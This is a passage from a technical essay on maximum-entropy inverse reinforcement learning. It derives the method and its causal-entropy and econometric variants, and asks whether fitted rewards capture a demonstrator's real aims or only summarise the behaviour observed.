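# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: does it recover a standard or only the behaviour it observes?

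## Inferring a reward from choices, and three meanings of "standard"

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does, such as a driver's routes over several months. The result is a reward function, r, which gives a numerical score to each action available to the agent in each situation. Maximum-entropy IRL, a common method, assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose an option the higher its reward. It looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Economists use nearly the same mathematics under the name "dynamic discrete choice", as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

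Researchers disagree about whether the resulting numbers represent the driver's real aims or are only a compact record of the turns the driver takes, good and bad alike. If they represent the driver's aims, they provide a standard for telling the driver's good turns from the bad ones. The disagreement starts from a model of choice that both fields share.

### A commute as a decision process

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes someone making a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. For a commuter choosing a route by car, each state specifies where the car is and anything else that affects what happens next, such as whether the motorway is jammed. The actions are the roads available at each place. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities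 depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

The process also has a reward function r(s, a), which here is minus the number of minutes a stretch of road takes. Its discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later relative to reward now. A policy π gives the probability that the commuter takes each action in each state, so it completely describes how the commuter drives without including the reasons.

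Suppose the slip road takes 2 minutes. With probability 0.8 it leads to a clear motorway and 8 more minutes of driving, and with probability 0.2 to a jam and 28 more. The back road takes 6 minutes and then another 10, whatever the traffic. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth:

slip road: −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −8 + 0.2 × −28) = −12.8

back road: −6 + 0.9 × −10 = −15

A commuter who wants the most reward takes the slip road. The general rule behind the sum is Bellman's equation, in which the value V of a state is the best that any action can achieve from there, counting what follows:

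V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it, while IRL starts with behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. The observer knows the roads and the traffic, watches the commuter (usually called the demonstrator) take the slip road morning after morning, and tries to infer the reward function r. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment.

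Inferring a reward from choices requires a rule for how rewards lead to choices, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first formal treatment of the problem, assumes the simplest such model, in which the demonstrator always chooses optimally. Other models allow for noise, so that good actions are more frequent than bad ones but no action is impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that the true relation between what people want and what they do is far more complicated than any of these models, and that a full account of it would settle many of the main questions of psychology and decision science.

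### Why anyone wants the reward

Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour was that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes in its introduction to the field. If roadworks close the slip road, a copied policy of "take the slip road" is useless, but someone who knows that the commuter cares about travel time can work out the next best route. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the argument to Russell and adds that even a small change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward unchanged. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast between a robot that repeats an expert's turns and one that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed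 limits or fewer stop signs.

Practical applications give this some support. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. That figure measures route quality, so it doesn't test whether the fitted numbers are what the travellers cared about.

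Economists also infer rewards to predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no indication of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences over cars under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. Gillingham's team found that lower taxes on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide and leave most citizens better off. The revenue and carbon results require a reward function that predicts what people will buy. The claim that most citizens would be better off also assumes that the fitted reward measures how well people's lives go, as they themselves judge it.

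That difference appears throughout the field. Ramachandran and Amir separate apprenticeship learning from reward learning and give each its own measure of error. In apprenticeship learning, or imitation, the error is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, as measured by the true reward. In reward learning, the error is the distance between the estimated reward and the true one. The first error can be zero while the second is large. Suppose the motorway has no traffic lights and the back road has four. An observer who concludes that the commuter hates traffic lights and is indifferent to minutes will reproduce the commute perfectly but be entirely wrong about what the commuter cares about.

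For imitation, any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) model the expert as maximising an unknown combination of known features, and fit a reward to learn the expert's task. The commentary *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that they insist the fitted reward need not be the expert's actual one.

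Preference elicitation requires the inferred preference to match the person's actual one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person's reward function sets the payoff for both the person and a robot, and the robot must learn that function in order to help. A robot that wrongly concluded that the commuter dislikes traffic lights would send them on a forty-minute detour to avoid one. Skalse and Abate likewise write that an imitator can tolerate an inferred preference that differs from the demonstrator's intentions, but someone trying to understand those intentions needs the two to match.

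Ng and Russell's case for the reward doesn't fit neatly into either of the two uses. Transfer to new roads is supposed to help the imitator, but the traffic-light reward transfers badly. Once travel time and the number of lights no longer go together on the new roads, the imitator also needs the right reward, or at least one that is right about what has changed.

### Many rewards fit the same choices

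Finding the right reward would be hard enough with perfect data, because the plain problem is ill-posed: it has far too many solutions. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given policy when the demonstrator chooses optimally. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for r if and only if, for every action a,

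(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, P_a is the table when it takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality has to hold for every state. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r lists the long-run value of each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the average value of the next state under the policy's own choice, minus the average under a. The condition therefore means that no other action would lead to a better next state on average, whatever state the agent is in.

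If r = 0, the left side of the formula is zero for every policy. A commuter who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one road to another, so taking the slip road every day is optimal, as is every other route. Amin and Singh stress that further observation never rules out this solution, because every possible behaviour is consistent with it. A noisy behavioural model such as the maximum-entropy one does rule it out in most cases, because under such a model an agent with no preferences would choose at random, and the commuter does not.

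The formula also shows that rescaling r doesn't change the choice, because multiplying r by any positive number preserves the sign of the left side. Measured in seconds, the slip road is worth −768 and the back road −900, and the commuter still takes the slip road. Adding the same constant c to every state's reward doesn't change the choice either, because each state's long-run value rises by c/(1 − γ), which cancels in the comparison. Amin and Singh consider this kind of ambiguity superficial, a question of whether to count in dollars or cents.

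*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, points out that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when the length of the episode is controlled. The commute ends on arrival, so a route with more stretches collects the constant more often. A third road made of three six-minute stretches would be worth −16.26 by the original count. Adding 20 to the reward for every stretch raises its value to 37.94, against 25.2 for the slip road, so the slower road now has the higher value. The review also cautions that when a demonstrator's choices are noisy, multiplying the reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the assumed amount of noise grows in proportion.

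Minutes and traffic lights are different things to care about, but the same commute is optimal for both, so this ambiguity is separate from the zero reward and the choice of units. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an agent keeps taking an action that returns it to its present state with probability 0.4 and sends it to either of two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain this behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure to identify the reward "a fact about the model": if two rewards produce the same distribution of behaviour, no method that works from that behaviour alone can tell them apart. Every IRL method therefore adds an assumption to choose among the candidate rewards.

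### What "standard" can mean

Even an observer who had somehow got down to a single reward would face a question about what it was. A standard is something to judge choices by, and it has to leave room for getting things wrong. A commuter who misses the exit while talking to a passenger has failed by the commuter's own lights. In the policy, the missed exit is one more thing the commuter does, with its own small probability. The word has at least three meanings in this debate:

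(a) the objective that the demonstrator's choices in fact serve, however imperfectly;

(b) what the demonstrator would endorse on reflection, with mistakes removed;

(c) what the demonstrator ought to do, whoever endorses it.

A woman pays every month for a gym membership and means to go on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but she spends nearly all of those evenings on the sofa. Her choices on the night may serve an objective in which comfort now counts for much more than health next year. Staying in is correct by that objective, which is a candidate for sense (a), although her monthly payments are evidence against it. When she looks at her attendance record on a quiet Sunday, she sincerely says that she should have gone, which is sense (b). If her father lives alone nearby, is just out of hospital, and has nobody else to check on him on those evenings, then perhaps she ought to be at his flat, even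 if she has not thought of it and would resist the idea. That is sense (c). The right action on the same Tuesday therefore differs across the three senses, while an observer's data consist of twelve payments and many evenings at home.

The distinctions are adapted from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, in which Gabriel (2020) asks what an AI system should align with and distinguishes revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel's reasons for not stopping at revealed preferences apply directly to the gym. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. People who have had little may also come to want little, so their choices reflect what they have learned to put up with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the point with a smaller example, in which a person clicks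 on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects what they value.

Gabriel observes that moving from (a) to (b), informed preferences, requires applying a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and that the exercise is then no longer strictly empirical. Someone has to decide what the filter removes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is more optimistic about using the preferences people show. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about these and can serve as a proxy for them, though not as the target.

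Sense (c) is further still from observed behaviour. Following Hume, Gabriel notes that full information and flawless means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including cruel ones, so a person could pass every test for (b) and still aim at the wrong thing. Appealing to objective interests does not solve this, since theft may be in someone's interest. Gabriel describes values as what one morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society", which is weaker than (c), where nobody's definition is final. The broader argument still applies to (c). What people do is a fact, and people can be mistaken, so what they ought to do does not follow from a record of what they do, however long. Most IRL research does not attempt to infer one from the other. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that learned rewards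 generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles. Whether (b) and (c) exist at all is a separate dispute.

There are three competing views of the fitted reward. The first is that, when the behavioural model is roughly right, the reward is the demonstrator's own standard in sense (a), recovered from noisy evidence. The second is that the reward only restates the behaviour in another notation, including both the sofa and the membership fee. The third is that the reward can become a standard, but only if someone adds assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that those assumptions cannot come from the behaviour.

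## How the maximum-entropy estimator works

The three views disagree about numbers produced by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which began as a way to imitate people. It grew out of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, in which the imitator reproduces general features of an expert's behaviour, such as the miles of motorway in an average trip, rather than every turn.

### Matching feature counts

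Suppose the reward is linear in some measured features, so that r = θ·f, where f lists the features of each step, such as miles of motorway or number of traffic lights, and θ holds one weight for each. The reward of a whole route ζ is then θ·f_ζ, where the feature counts f_ζ are the totals along the route. If an imitator's routes have the same average feature counts as the driver's, they also have the same average reward, whatever the weights are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* shows that if the two sets of averages are within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the average rewards differ by at most ε.

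Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this result to avoid needing the true weights. It keeps a list of policies, and in each round it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin falls below ε, some policy or mixture of policies on the list performs about as well as the expert, even if the last weights found are very different from the expert's.

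An imitator can match the driver's counts in more than one way. Suppose three roads to the office contain 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and a driver averages 8 miles a trip. The driver might take the ten-mile road on 80% of trips and the road with no motorway on the rest. Taking the ten-mile road on 60% of trips and the five-mile road on 40% gives the same average. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that apprenticeship learning needs such mixtures whenever the demonstrator is less than optimal, but has no rule for choosing among them. They also criticise an alternative that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every other by a clear margin. There may be no such reward when people drive imperfectly.

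### The most random distribution that fits

The maximum-entropy estimator selects the distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among all those that match the counts. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one route is certain and greatest when all routes are equally likely. In the three-road example, the 80/20 mixture has entropy 0.50 and the 60/40 mixture 0.67. The maximum among distributions that match the counts is 0.81, with about 8% of trips on the road with no motorway, 24% on the five-mile road and 68% on the ten-mile road.

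An argument that goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes supports this choice: any less random distribution adds a preference for which the counts give no evidence. The 80/20 mixture, for example, never uses the five-mile road, but an average of 8 miles is no reason to think that the driver avoids it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, which is that the maximum-entropy distribution gives the smallest expected loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that match the data. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened.

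The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Write f̃ for the observed average feature counts. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the feature counts and μ to the total probability:

L = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + μ = 0, and therefore

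P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ)

Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.72. For the three roads, θ is 0.21 per mile, so every extra five miles of motorway makes a road 2.9 times as likely.

The weights θ entered this calculation as multipliers, and a multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the constraint changes. Raising the required average slightly above 8 miles lowers the greatest possible entropy by 0.21 per mile. So far, θ measures how far matching the driver's average moves the distribution away from an even spread.

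### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A statistician would reach the same weights from the opposite direction. Assume at the outset that the driver has a reward θ·f and picks routes with probability proportional to exp(θ·f_ζ), then look for the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of a recorded trip is

θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

Substituting the exponential formula back into the Lagrangian leaves ln Z(θ) − θ·f̃, the same expression with its sign reversed. The dual of the entropy problem is to minimise this quantity over θ, so both methods give the same weights.

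The two derivations make different assumptions about the driver, however. Maximum likelihood assumes that the driver wants things and chooses noisily. The entropy argument assumes nothing beyond a table of averages, so it would apply equally well to the routes of something that wants nothing, such as driftwood. The fitted value of θ does not show which description is true of the driver.

The slope of the log-likelihood is simple:

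gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If a driver covers more motorway than expected, the weight on motorway should rise. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood is concave, so repeated small steps along the gradient lead to its maximum.

For example, a driver has two equally long routes, only one of which is a motorway, and takes the motorway on 80% of trips. The only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the other road, so the predicted share of motorway trips is exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)).

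At θ = 0 the prediction is 50% and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the whole gradient each time moves θ to 0.30, then 0.53, then 0.70, which raises the predicted share to 57%, 63% and 67%. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 80%, and θ converges to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where exp(θ) = 4.

With only two routes, the average already fixes the probabilities at 80% and 20%, so the entropy principle has no ambiguity to resolve. The exponential rule only converts these probabilities into a difference in reward between the routes. It makes each route's probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), where the temperature λ sets how random the choices are. Multiplying the rewards and λ by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the unit of reward depends on λ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice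 of setting λ to 1 and reporting rewards in the resulting units.

If a driver took the motorway on every recorded trip, no finite θ would match the data, because the predicted share approaches 100% only as θ goes to infinity. Ziebart and colleagues therefore use an optimisation method that limits large weights. They cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that gives a statistical reason for doing so, which is that allowing for sampling error in the observed counts is equivalent to penalising the size of the weights.

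### Three paths and the algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues use a simple map to explain why the estimator assigns probabilities to whole routes, even though a driver chooses one turn at a time. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then fork, while path 3 is separate from the start. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each path a probability of one third.

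They compare it with a rule that Ramachandran and Amir use in their Bayesian method. This rule makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward from taking that action and choosing perfectly afterwards. At A the two roads have the same Q*, so each gets 50%. One road then forks, so the three paths get 25%, 25% and 50%. The paths have equal rewards but unequal probabilities because of where the roads split, and the return trip from B to A has a different distribution. In some environments, the best policy under this rule isn't the most probable one.

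The maximum-entropy answer can also be computed turn by turn. This is necessary because the number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length. Each iteration of the 2008 algorithm has four steps, which the same map illustrates if every stretch of road has reward 0.

1. The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1. For each action, it multiplies exp(reward) by the Z of the place the action leads to, and it adds up the results for all the actions available at a place. The fork has Z = 1 + 1 = 2, and A has Z = 2 + 1 = 3.
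2. An action's probability is its share of the local total. At A the shared stretch gets 2/3 and path 3 gets 1/3, and at the fork each branch gets 1/2, so every path ends up with one third.
3. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at A and moves it along the roads according to those probabilities, which gives the expected number of visits to every place. Multiplying visits by features gives the predicted feature counts.
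4. The weight update adds a fraction of the gradient to θ, and the cycle repeats until predicted and observed counts agree.

With rewards of 0, Z is the number of paths that remain. The shared stretch is twice as likely as path 3 because it leads to twice as many ways of finishing. This let the team apply the method to taxi routes on a Pittsburgh road network of more than 300,000 segments.

A drawback of counting paths is that the predictions, and therefore the weights, depend on how finely each part of the map is drawn. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would call them one route, but the formula still gives the pair two thirds of the trips.

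### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The calculation so far assumes that the driver's actions fully determine the route. When outcomes are partly random, the 2008 paper multiplies exp(θ·f_ζ) by the probability of the transitions along the path. It presents this as an approximation that requires randomness to have only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose that the commuter's slip road now leads to a jam half the time, and ignore discounting. The trip that way takes either 10 or 30 minutes, an average of 20, against 16 by the back road, so a sensible commuter takes the back road. The 2008 formula scores the slip road as

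ln(0.5 × e^−10 + 0.5 × e^−30) = −10.69

against −16 for the back road, and so makes the slip road about 200 times as likely. Because e^−30 is tiny compared with e^−10, the jam hardly enters the sum. Gleave and Toyer describe the error as a model in which the agent can pay a "log cost" to get the outcome it wants. Here the commuter seems able to buy a clear motorway for ln 2, or 0.69 of a minute.

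This also distorts the estimated reward. A commuter might take the back road on 95% of mornings to avoid the jam. The 2008 formula can't predict the back road on more than about 52% of mornings, whatever weight it gives to minutes. If motorway driving is also a feature, the fit will close the gap by attributing to the commuter a dislike of motorways that they don't have.

The repair came in 2010. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapt the principle to information that arrives step by step, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops it into a general approach to decisions, games and control. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path has two parts, the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment. Maximising the total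 favours actions with uncertain outcomes merely because they are uncertain. Causal entropy keeps only the agent's part:

H = E[ −Σ γᵗ ln π(a_t | s_t) ]

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends only on what has already happened. The commuter has to choose before knowing about the jam. When nothing is random, the second part is zero, and the 2008 and 2010 methods are the same except in how they treat discounting.

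Maximising causal entropy subject to matching feature counts involves the same Lagrangian steps as before, now with one probability for each action in each state. The log-probability of an action comes out as its immediate reward, plus the reward and entropy expected afterwards, minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With Q for the sum of the rewards and entropy, V for the normalising term and a general temperature λ, the result is:

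Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summing over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, and the third is the softmax policy. The soft equations differ from Bellman's original only in replacing the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp, so V is called the soft value. If a state has two actions, each with Q = 5, and λ = 1, its ordinary value is 5 and its soft value is 5 + ln 2, or about 5.69. The difference disappears as λ approaches zero.

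The first line now takes a plain average over chance outcomes, before any exponential. The slip road is worth −20 and the back road −16, so at λ = 1 the commuter prefers the back road by about 55 to 1. The model now easily fits a commuter who takes the back road on 95% of mornings, with a penalty of 0.74 per minute.

Applying the equations repeatedly, starting from any guess, converges to their solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution for a given reward. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. This calculation replaces the backward pass, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

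Gleave and Toyer write that the similarity to Bellman's equation makes it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret θ as the weights of a reward function. The hedge is fair, because the similarity shows only that the demonstrator's fitted behaviour is what a soft planner with reward θ·f would do, not that the demonstrator is a soft planner.

They also prove that the gradient remains observed minus expected feature counts, and that the equivalence with maximum likelihood still holds. The equivalence is only approximate with a finite set of demonstrations, because the recorded jams won't occur at exactly their true frequency. Maximum likelihood also allows rewards that aren't linear in the features. The feature-matching argument doesn't apply to these rewards, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

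### The economists' version

Economists had these formulas more than twenty years earlier, from a different explanation of why people's choices vary. In the dynamic discrete choice model that John Rust published in 1987, each action a has a reward r(s, a) that the researcher can model, plus a shock ε(a) that only the decision maker sees. The decision maker always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a) and never randomises. The researcher doesn't see the shocks, so can only assign probabilities to the actions.

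If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability that action a has the highest value is exactly the softmax formula. The expected value of the best option is the log-sum-exp, so the soft Bellman equations also follow, with the spread of the shocks replacing λ. Maximum-entropy IRL also uses the same two loops as Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm, which Rawat and Rust describe. An outer loop adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each trial value.

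The entropy term also has a counterpart in the economists' model. When a person chooses action a, the hidden shock in its favour averages −λ ln π(a | s). Suppose λ = 1 and a driver uses the motorway on 80% of trips. The shock in favour of the motorway averages −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on the trips where the driver takes it. The shock in favour of the other road averages −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on the remaining trips, which is larger because the rarer choice takes a stronger reason. The average over all trips is 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80/20 choice.

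The model assumes Gumbel shocks largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and explain that normally distributed shocks, a natural alternative, give no such closed formulas. The standard model also assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next. If a driver takes the back road every Thursday to drop a child at school, the model treats each week's choice as the result of an unrelated shock, even though the reason is the same every week.

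### What the randomness means

The same fitted probabilities therefore allow several explanations of why the driver leaves the motorway on one trip in five.

On the economists' account, the driver takes the back road for reasons the observer can't see, such as a parcel to collect, and is right to do so. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method treats the variation as error, so taking the back road is a mistake. Gleave and Toyer likewise say the entropy bonus allows the algorithm to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Taken literally, though, the mathematics of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning describes an agent that values randomising for its own sake, with a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy.

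Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to a more plausible source for the same formula in work by Matějka and McKay, where entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. People who allocate their attention optimally also choose with softmax probabilities. That result covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require a model of how people's beliefs change as they learn.

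Some of these explanations predict different behaviour. The Bayesian method assumes that the agent plans as if it will make every later choice perfectly, while the soft Bellman equations assume that its plan accounts for variation in those choices. On the map with three paths, the Bayesian method gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the soft Bellman equations give one third each. But unseen reasons and a taste for variety give identical choice probabilities in every state.

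They do not give identical advice. Suppose the fit assigns the motorway a reward of 1.39 and the other road 0, and someone proposes a navigation app that either sends the driver down the motorway every day or picks a road by lottery, with the driver's own odds of 80 to 20. The average value of each arrangement to the driver is:

| Why the choices vary | Driver chooses | Always motorway | 80/20 lottery |
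|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Unseen reasons | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Taste for variety | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

If the departures from the motorway are mistakes, the app that always chooses the motorway helps. If the driver has reasons for them, that app does harm, and the lottery does more harm because it sends the driver down the back road on the wrong days. If the driver just likes variety, the lottery does no harm. All three rows use the same data and the same fitted reward. A standard is meant to correct the driver, and whether the fitted model can do that depends on how we interpret the noise, which the fit does not determine.

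### Larger problems and current practice

The original algorithm needs a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, which are available from a road map but not from a robot's camera. Later versions replace θ·f with a neural network and estimate the predicted half of the gradient from samples. In guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, a policy that takes little compute to run generates sample paths. The algorithm weights each path by exp(reward) divided by the probability that this policy would have produced it, which corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution. A few steps of reinforcement learning then improve the sampling policy under the current reward, and the cycle repeats without solving the whole planning problem.

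Adversarial IRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, sets two networks against each other. One is a policy, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert has a prescribed form:

D(s, a) = exp(g(s, a)) / (exp(g(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy is trained to make the discriminator classify its behaviour as the expert's. Its reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to g − ln π. Here g is the learned reward and −ln π is the entropy bonus, so this adversarial training is another way of doing maximum-entropy IRL. A related method by Ho and Ermon directly matches the expert's frequencies of states and actions.

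The shortcuts bring back old problems. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning relies on the 2008 formula, which is correct only in deterministic environments, and that many of the main results about adversarial IRL have the same restriction. They also describe a problem with tasks that end when the agent fails, such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop without falling. A fixed positive reward for every step until the fall is enough to produce competent-looking hopping. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive everywhere, so the robot can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the expert. They recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes.

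Recent work still uses the core of the method. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward to the behaviour of payment fraudsters by maximising the log-likelihood of their actions, using sampled feature counts and alternating updates of reward and policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) builds on discounted causal entropy and the soft Bellman equation. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses the 2008 form, inferring a demonstrator's goal from a path likelihood that multiplies transition probabilities by exponentiated reward. According to Gleave and Toyer's analysis, this form is safe only where outcomes are close to certain.

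*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two steps that the original algorithm performs together. It first estimates the demonstrator's policy with an ordinary classifier, which predicts the action from the state without using a reward. It then turns the policy into a reward by solving a linear version of Bellman's equation with regression. This second step has a unique answer only after the researcher fixes part of the reward in advance, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. Changing that choice gives a different reward for the same policy, without further use of the demonstrations.

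## The view that the fitted reward is the demonstrator's own standard

Ng and Russell, quoted by Rawat and Rust, had two reasons for inferring rewards: to model how animals and people learn, and to build machines that behave well. The first aim is more ambitious because the inferred reward must be true of the animal or person being modelled. Structural econometricians such as Rust share this aim. They call a policy such as "motorway on 80% of trips" a reduced-form model, because it only summarises behaviour. To build a structural model, they work back from the policy to the preferences and beliefs that produced it.

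On this view, the softmax rule roughly describes how well people pursue their objective, and the fitted reward measures that objective, which is a standard in sense (a).

### What a reward adds to a policy

Ng and Russell argued that a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. For a single destination, a plain table of rewards saves nothing. It has one number for each action in each state, and the policy has slightly fewer because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With more destinations, the rewards become the shorter description because, as Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, a policy needs a separate set of turns for each destination, while one set of rewards works for all of them. In a town with 1,000 stretches of road and three exits from each, that means 3,000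 rewards against 3 million probabilities. Features shorten the description further. Ziebart and colleagues used 22, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, for a Pittsburgh road network with 900,000 possible turns.

If so few numbers reproduce drivers' choices across thousands of different trips, a natural explanation is that drivers care about roughly the things those numbers represent. This argument is suggestive at best, because a few numbers can also summarize a habit well.

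Transfer gives the view firmer support. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. Ho and Ermon's frequency-matching method failed completely on the damaged robot, but with the reward from adversarial IRL, the robot developed a new crawling gait. The expert's goal still applied even though the expert's old movements were useless to the damaged robot. Rewards transfer like this only under certain conditions, which later theorems state exactly.

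A fitted reward also allows some of the demonstrator's choices to be mistakes. For the driver who uses the motorway on 80% of trips, the motorway's fitted advantage is 1.39, with a standard error of 0.5 from 25 recorded trips or 0.05 from 2,500. If the other 20% are random slips, they affect the size of the advantage but not its sign, as long as the driver chooses the better road more often than not. The reward therefore ranks the motorway first even on trips when the driver took the other road, while the policy only gives those trips a probability of 20%. Google Maps uses its fitted reward this way, returning the route with the highest reward rather than sampling one with the travellers' own probabilities. The argument depends on the slips being random, since a mistake that recurs in the same direction shifts the estimate.

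Economists also value rewards because they allow judgements of welfare. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, reports a model of commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area with a weight of −0.0689 on each minute of walking and −0.0284 on cost, measured in minutes of the commuter's own pay. The ratio is 2.43, so a minute's walk is as unwelcome as losing 2.43 minutes' pay. If a transport authority moves a bus stop and adds ten minutes to someone's daily walk, the loss is about 24 minutes' pay a day under the model. The temperature cancels out of the ratio, so the answer doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of reward. A copied policy contains the share of people who take the bus, but no exchange rate between walking and money.

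### Routes the model had not seen

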